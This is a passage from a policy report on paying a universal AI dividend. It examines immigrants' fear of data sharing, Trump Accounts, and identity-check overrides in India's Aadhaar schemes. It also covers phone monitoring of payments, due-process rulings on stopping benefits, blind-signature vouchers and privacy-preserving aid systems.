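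The decline may have causes other than fear. The Maryland accountant said that some clients had been deported and others had left. A 2025 law also gave immigrants less reason to file by stopping parents without a Social Security number from claiming the child tax credit, even for children who are citizens. That change first affected returns filed in 2026, so it doesn't easily explain the fall in Massachusetts the year before. The non-profit's waiting list began to shrink as soon as President Trump returned to office, before the IRS signed the agreement. This suggests that people feared immigration enforcement generally, and that the sharing of tax data may have added to an existing decline.

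National figures can't yet settle the question. The number of active ITINs fell from 5.4 million in 2021 to about 5 million in October 2025, but an ITIN expires only after three years without use. Someone who filed in 2024 and then stopped would be counted as active until the end of 2027.

In April 2025, when the agreement was new, the Yale Budget Lab estimated that the government could lose between $147 billion and $479 billion in tax revenue over ten years, though it acknowledged "considerable uncertainty", according to Fortune (2025). The forecast indicates how much lost trust might cost, but it isn't evidence that people have stopped filing. A sharp fall in filings by ITIN holders who have no children and still live in the country would point much more clearly to fear, because these filers never had a child credit to lose.

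Earlier surveys make a large effect plausible. Route Fifty's *One-Fourth of Low-Income Immigrant Households Avoided Public Benefits in 2020* (2021) reports that in December 2020, 27.5% of adults in low-income immigrant families said they or a relative had avoided benefits or other help because of immigration concerns. The figure was 26.2% a year earlier, so it did not fall even though many of these families lost income during the pandemic. The survey predates the IRS agreement by years and relies on self-reports, but it was national.

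Some of those families include citizens who would be owed an AI dividend. A child born in Texas might miss out because a parent was afraid to put the family's address on a form. Paying the child automatically would remove the form, but the government would still have to hold the address or account details that the parent wanted to keep private.

### Trump Accounts as a channel

Congress created Trump Accounts in 2025 for children under 18 who have a Social Security number. The money goes into funds that track the US stock market, and families generally can't withdraw it until the year the child turns 18. Citizens born from 2025 to 2028 also qualify for $1,000 from the government.

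The accounts solve one problem with the pandemic payments, because the government doesn't need to find a bank account or post a debit card when a child already has an account in their own name. Automatic enrolment also helps children whose parents would never have applied. A dividend meant as savings for children could use the accounts, as Musk's promised gift of SpaceX shares would, with little new administration.

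These accounts are much less suitable for a dividend that people live on, because withdrawals are locked. Adults, who make up 79% of the population, can't open one, and neither can children without a Social Security number.

Congress could let people keep the accounts for life and receive cash through them from the age of 18. But only about 3.3 million of the 60 million children enrolled so far would turn 18 each year, so after ten years roughly one adult in eight would have an account. To pay everyone else sooner, the government would have to open accounts for adults too. It would again have to identify people who file no tax return and work out where to send their money.

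## Safeguards and the evidence for each

Governments and researchers have proposed many ways to protect people from a bad payment system, but few have been properly tested. The best evidence is for phoning recipients to ask whether they got their money, which researchers tested in a large randomised trial. The case for the others rests mostly on court rulings, mathematical proofs and the experience of a few schemes.

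### Paying people when the scanner fails

An override protects people who are owed money but can't pass the identity check. On 14 October 2026 India's social justice ministry issued a notification that, according to Jagran Josh's *PM CARES for Children Scholarship* (2026), covers only one scholarship scheme for schoolchildren and introduces an Aadhaar requirement. Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) wrongly presented it as a general promise of benefits without Aadhaar.

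The notification softens that requirement. The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026) reports that no child will lose the scholarship because a check fails or because they have no Aadhaar number. A child without a number has to apply for one, and in the meantime the family can show the enrolment slip, proof of age, and a document linking the child to a parent or legal guardian. The scheme is for children who lost parents during the pandemic, so an aunt who took in her nephew without going to court may have trouble providing the last document.

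A notification two days later set similar rules for another school scholarship. Officials must keep a record of the children they pay through the exception and audit it from time to time, according to Patrika's *Aadhaar Authentication Rules* (2026).

Ministries write these rules from a template in UIDAI's *Circular No. 13 of 2025* (2025), and if they follow it exactly, they can publish without further vetting by UIDAI. The October notification is therefore better evidence that Aadhaar requirements are still spreading than that the government is retreating from them.

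The Ministry of Rural Development (2026) issued a notification in August for the national work scheme, which now guarantees each rural household 125 days of work a year. It sets out what should happen when a worker's fingerprint fails:

1. The official offers a face scan, an iris scan or a one-time code, where feasible.
2. If none of these is possible, the official can scan the square QR code on the worker's Aadhaar card or letter. The code carries UIDAI's digital signature, which a forger can't copy, and the official can check it offline.
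3. The department must also follow a 2017 government memorandum on handling exceptions.

The QR code helps people who have no phone. But it shows only that the card is genuine, so the official still has to check that the right person is holding it. The notification also says that benefits "may" be given this way, which leaves officials room to refuse.

One-time codes are the cheapest way to override a failed biometric check. In October 2026, officials in Kushinagar district, Uttar Pradesh, told ration dealers to use them for older people whose fingerprints or eye scans fail, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). One sub-district there has 184 ration shops and 85,546 ration cards.

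A code works only if the recipient has access to the phone registered with Aadhaar, and Muralidharan and colleagues write that few ration recipients have a reliable number correctly linked to it. Older people are more likely than others to have both worn fingerprints and no phone. Suppose that 10% of recipients have unreadable prints and 40% have no linked phone. If the two problems were unrelated, 4% of recipients would be unable to use either method. If 80% of the people with unreadable prints had no linked phone, the share would be 8%.

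Codes also allow some fraud. A relative who has the phone can collect the food, and a dealer could ask an elderly customer to read out a code and then give them nothing. Face scans don't require a phone. UIDAI announced them for the ration system in September, according to Business Standard's *UIDAI announces 5 initiatives to make Aadhaar services more accessible* (2026). They should help people with worn fingertips, but not people whose ration card isn't linked to an Aadhaar number.

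India has, on paper, allowed overrides for failed Aadhaar authentication for nine years. After Santoshi Kumari's death in Jharkhand in 2017, the government planned to try coupons, offline cards and one-time codes (Business Standard, *Govt to sort out Aadhaar glitches*, 2017). It also issued two sets of instructions on exceptions that autumn and winter, which UIDAI sent to the states again in its *Guidelines on use of Aadhaar under section 7 of the Aadhaar Act* (2019). Sanjay Dhotre, then a junior minister, told parliament that "no resident can be denied benefits on the basis of Authentication failure".

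In practice, at least at first, most ration dealers turned people away, The Hans India (2017) reported, because the exception required an official to check documents and no state could post an official at every shop. The article also reported that Jharkhand's monthly ration transactions fell from 4.76 million in December 2016 to 3.77 million in April 2017. That fall is weak evidence of refusals, since Jharkhand was also cancelling ration cards at the time. The explanation is still convincing, because a dealer loses nothing by sending someone home, whereas the banks in Andhra Pradesh earned a commission on each payment and their agents could take a fingerprint on paper. The Andhra Pradesh trial did not measure the effect of those fallbacks separately.

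People also have to know that an override exists. In November 2026 Delhi made Aadhaar voluntary for its Unified Citizen Data Platform and required the IT department to tell people about the alternatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026). Telling people about the alternatives costs very little, and more schemes should do it.

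Any override will let some impostors collect payments. Suppose a million people are due $85 each, 20,000 of them fail the fingerprint check, and 5% of those who fail are impostors. Paying all 20,000 loses $85,000 to fraud and gets about $1.6 million to 19,000 people who are owed it. Refusing them all makes sense only if paying one impostor is at least 19 times as bad as leaving one entitled person unpaid. The share of impostors would probably rise as thieves learned about the override, so the payer should record each use and visit a random sample of the people who used it.

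A payer can also reduce the need for overrides by checking people's identities less often. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that verifying each person once, or every few years, may be enough if the main problem is fake names on the list. Checking at every collection is more useful where people can collect from any shop, because the shop has to know how much they have already taken.

### Phoning people to ask whether they got paid

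A payment office knows how much money it sent, but not whether the right person received it. Local officials know more, but have a reason to make their work look good. J-PAL's *Using Cell Phones to Monitor the Delivery of Government Payments to Farmers* explains the alternative of asking recipients directly.

In 2018, Telangana began a payment called Rythu Bandhu ("Friend of a Farmer") for people who owned farmland. Local agriculture officials were responsible for handing out the cheques. The programme paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers.

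*Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which officials in randomly chosen sub-districts, but not elsewhere, were told that calls to farmers would measure how well they delivered the money. The announcement led to 7.8% fewer farmers going unpaid. About 17% of farmers in the other areas never got their money, so this meant about 13 more people paid out of every 1,000.

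That is a small improvement, but it was very cheap. The World Bank's *India* (2025), which documents the trial's data, puts the cost at 3.6 cents per extra dollar delivered. Andhra Pradesh's smartcards cost about 10 cents per dollar of theft prevented in the work scheme, and 72 cents in the pension scheme. Extra money delivered and theft prevented aren't quite the same measure, but phoning people is clearly good value. A few calls can be enough because officials don't know who will be phoned.

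More than nine-tenths of the farmers who would otherwise have gone unpaid still went unpaid. Some had probably moved away or were in a dispute over their land, problems that a more diligent official could not fix. The trial covered the programme's first payments, so it can't show whether officials would keep trying harder if they learned that officials with bad results faced no consequences.

Phone surveys miss people without phones, who may be the most likely to go unpaid. J-PAL notes that 62% of people in low-income countries had a mobile subscription in 2017. A dividend payer would need to visit some of the people it couldn't phone. It would also need to choose whom to call from a list of everyone it owes, because a list of completed payments would leave out the people it had failed to pay. Even the list of everyone it owes would omit people who had never enrolled.

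A small survey can be useful. If 2% of people in a district go unpaid, calling 1,000 randomly chosen people there would usually measure that rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. Calling them again a few months later would also show whether the same people kept missing payments.

### Notice and a hearing before payment stops

In the 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare with seven days' notice. The family could object in writing, but could get a hearing only after the money had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled by five to three that this violated the constitutional right to due process. Justice William Brennan wrote that stopping aid during a dispute could deprive an eligible person "of the very means by which to live".

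The ruling requires the state, before ending someone's aid, to give them notice of the reasons and a chance to speak to an impartial official, present evidence and question witnesses. Recipients can bring a lawyer, although the state doesn't have to provide one. The official must explain the decision and base it on the evidence at the hearing. Letting recipients respond only by letter was not enough, because many could not write well enough to argue their case.

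Suppose software matches a dividend recipient, Maria Lopez, to the death record of another Maria Lopez. Under *Goldberg*, the payer would have to write to her before stopping her payments, give the reported death as the reason, and name the record it relied on. If she asked for a hearing, her payments would continue until an official decided. She can't cross-examine a program, so she would need to see the two records it matched, and the official would need the authority to overrule the match. A company's claim that its matching method is a trade secret should not prevent this.

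If nobody replied, the payer could stop the payments but keep the money in Lopez's name for a year or two. This would quickly end most payments to people who have died, while letting a living person who missed the letter recover what they were owed.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows how a notice can fail. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The software sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking after they found work, then treated silence as grounds for finding fraud. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the decisions the software had made alone, it found that 93% were wrong. A payer should therefore send a notice in more than one way and never treat silence as proof of fraud.

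Hearings for a national dividend would be affordable. If a payer moved to cut off 1% of 342 million recipients each year and one in ten of them asked for a hearing, there would be 342,000 hearings a year. An official who held four a day could hold about 880 a year, so the payer would need roughly 390 officials. If payments continued during each two-month case and every recipient lost, the extra payments would total $58 million, less than 0.02% of a $350 billion dividend.

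Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent that the government could rarely recover such money from poor families, and that it would respond by accepting new applicants more slowly. The second objection is more serious, because people wrongly kept off a list have a weaker claim to a hearing than people already on it. This objection applies less to a universal dividend, which would have few eligibility rules to tighten.

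American courts might not require a hearing before a dividend stops. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that the government could stop disability benefits before holding a hearing, partly because those benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on being poor. A dividend paid regardless of income looks more like those benefits than welfare does. But Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that George Eldridge's family had lost its home and furniture after the benefits stopped. If many people came to live on a dividend, they would need a hearing before payments stopped, as *Goldberg* required for welfare, however the law classified the dividend.

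These rights also protect only what a law already entitles people to, so they would not stop Congress from cutting everyone's payment. And they bind governments, not a private company or foundation that pays a dividend from its own shares. Private payers would have to promise hearings in a contract or trust deed that recipients could enforce.

### A choice of payment providers, including cash

If recipients can choose where to collect their money, a bank that treats them badly can lose their business, and people without a phone or bank account can still get cash. There is little direct evidence for offering this choice. Zambia lets women in one programme choose among banks, mobile money companies and the post office, and pays the chosen provider a fee. This shows that a fairly poor country can run such a system, but not how much better off the women are than with a single good provider.

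There is better evidence that the payment method matters. *Payment Mechanisms and Antipoverty Programs* (Aker, Boumnijel, McClelland and Tierney, 2016) reports a trial in Niger during a food crisis, in which some villages received aid in cash and others by mobile money. Families paid by phone had more varied diets, and their children ate about a third of a meal more each day. The researchers attribute this partly to women saving time and having more control over the money. However, the programme gave out the phones and assigned the payment method, so the result doesn't justify forcing phones on people who want cash.

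Cash costs more to deliver, but not enough to rule it out. If 5% of Americans took an $85 monthly dividend in cash and agents charged the 2% commission that banks earned in Andhra Pradesh, the fees would be about $350 million a year, or 0.1% of all dividends paid. However, a 2025 presidential order required the US government to stop issuing most paper cheques, with exceptions for people who can't use electronic payments. A 2023 federal survey found that about 4% of American households had no bank account.

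Letting people switch providers also makes it possible for companies to redirect payments without recipients' knowledge, as happened when Airtel became the default destination for millions of Indians' gas subsidies. A payer could prevent this by confirming each change with the recipient and waiting a few days before it takes effect. But a woman leaving a violent husband may need to move her payment the same day, so an official should be able to skip the wait.

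### Vouchers that the payer can't trace

Legal rules can forbid a payer from tracking how people use their money, and cryptography can make some tracking impossible, as zero-knowledge proofs do for World ID.

The cryptographer David Chaum published the blind signature method in 1983. It lets a payer sign a voucher without seeing it, a bit like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.

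For example, a payer might publish the numbers 3 and 33 and keep the number 7 secret. To sign a number, the payer raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and uses the remainder as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the third power, dividing by 33 and seeing whether the remainder is the original number.

1. A recipient picks 19 as a voucher number and 2 as a disguise. They calculate 2 × 2 × 2 × 19 = 152, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 33, and send the payer 20.
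2. The payer checks that this person is due a payment, records that they have had it, and signs 20. The result is 26.
3. The recipient divides 26 by the disguise, 2, and gets 13, which is a valid signature for 19.
4. A shop or bank sends the payer the voucher number 19 and the signature 13. Since 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19, the payer accepts the voucher and adds 19 to its list of used numbers.

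The payer knows that it signed 20 for a particular person, but many other voucher numbers could also have been disguised as 20, so it can't tell that 19 was that person's. It can still refuse the voucher if anyone tries to use it twice. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could work out the secret 7 from a number as small as 33.

These vouchers would stop a payer from learning which shop, clinic or political party received the money, but they wouldn't hide that someone had claimed a dividend. All vouchers would need to be worth the same, or an unusual amount could identify its owner. If only one person in a village collected a voucher that week, anyone could guess who spent it. Losing an unspent voucher would be like losing cash, because the payer wouldn't know which number to cancel. The mathematics is sound, but Chaum's electronic cash company, DigiCash, went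 bankrupt in 1998.

Wang, Lueks and colleagues (2023) designed a system for handing out aid in *Not Yet Another Digital ID*, working with the International Committee of the Red Cross. In a war, a list of families receiving aid can become a list of targets. Their design avoids keeping one:

1. A worker confirms that a family qualifies, then stores its entitlement and a secret number on a smart card or phone that the family keeps.
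2. Each time the station hands out aid, the card uses its secret to produce a code for that round, much as World ID does for each payment.
3. The station checks the code against those already used that round. If it is new, the family gets its aid. If someone has already used it, the station refuses.
4. Auditors can check that the codes and amounts add up to the aid the station gave out, without learning who the families are.

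A check that stops a family from claiming twice with one card may not stop it from registering twice and getting two cards. *Janus* (2024), by Edalatnejad and colleagues, addresses this by comparing encrypted biometrics and revealing only whether the person is already registered. This still requires a biometric database, but reduces the risk of having one.

The evidence for both designs consists of mathematical analysis and performance tests. These are strong evidence of what an attacker could learn from the system, but they don't show how often people in a crowded camp would lose their cards or whether a hurried worker would replace them.

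### Legal limits on data and on new conditions

A law can forbid other agencies from using the records kept to pay a dividend, and can require the payer to delete them. Such limits have slowed immigration officials' use of American tax records, but lawmakers can remove them, so it is safer for the payer not to collect a record in the first place. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of the US census, and historians later found that the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C.

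Some data should stay separate even if both agencies have good reasons to hold it. According to Moneycontrol Hindi, an Indian minister suggested in November 2026 that the government might pay benefits using biometrics and voter card numbers, because Aadhaar cards are too easy to get. That might reduce fraud, but it would put the same number on welfare and electoral records. Venezuela's ruling party used a similar link to chase up welfare recipients who hadn't voted.

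Laws protect people against new conditions less than many assume. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into the US Social Security system for 19 years and began drawing his pension in 1955. The government deported him the next year for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal, and stopped his pension under a law passed in 1954. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five to four. It reasoned that Congress needs to be able to change the system, so contributors don't own their future benefits.

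American courts block some conditions on benefits, such as requiring recipients to give up free speech. A dividend law could go further by listing the only reasons for withholding a payment, such as death or moving abroad, and letting recipients sue if officials add others. A later Congress could still repeal the law. A constitutional rule would be much harder to undo, but also harder to correct if the list turned out to be wrong.

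The United Nations has tried to set international standards. In September 2024 its technology office and its development programme, UNDP, published the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework. DPI, or digital public infrastructure, means shared systems such as digital IDs and instant payments. The framework's 18 principles include not excluding people, protecting privacy by design and giving people an effective remedy when something goes wrong.

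The framework is voluntary. Countries don't ratify it, and no court or inspector enforces it. In the UNDP article *Bridging AI and DPI for Long-term Development*, Ilavarasan (2025) says that Brazil's work on safeguards and Finland's secure data exchange have informed the principles. This doesn't mean that either country has agreed to follow them.

A recipient whose scan fails therefore can't appeal to the UN. The framework could have more force if a funder required it. A global AI dividend fund, for example, could refuse to pay through any national system without an override or appeals process, and hire auditors to check. But a strict refusal would leave everyone in that country unpaid, so the fund would need another way to pay them in place before it threatened to refuse.

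### When safeguards conflict

Several of these safeguards need information that other safeguards would remove. A payer can't survey recipients by phone if it has no list of them. It could ask people to volunteer a phone number when they enrol, but those who most fear the authorities would be the least likely to agree, so the survey would miss their problems.

Storing less data can also make a wrongful refusal harder to prove. Suppose a station turns a woman away in June. If the payer keeps a central register, an official can look up her name and see that she received nothing. In a design like the one by Wang and colleagues, the station has only a list of codes. Her card could, in principle, produce June's code again, and if that code wasn't on the list, this would prove that nobody had used the card that month. It wouldn't prove that she had come to the station, and she couldn't prove anything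 if she had lost the card.

It would help if stations had to give a signed, dated receipt to everyone they turned away. People would then hold the evidence themselves and could decide whether to show it. But a dishonest worker could refuse to give a receipt, so someone would still have to visit stations unannounced.

If the payer does keep records, they have to last long enough for people to use them in appeals. India's Supreme Court told UIDAI to delete authentication records after six months, which protects people from having years of their movements on file. But if someone took seven months to find a lawyer, the record of their failed scan would be gone. A payer could require appeals to be made before the records are deleted, or it could keep the records of people who have complained until it settles their cases and delete everyone else's on time. The second option is fairer to people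 who are slow to get help, as long as a phone call is enough to make a complaint.
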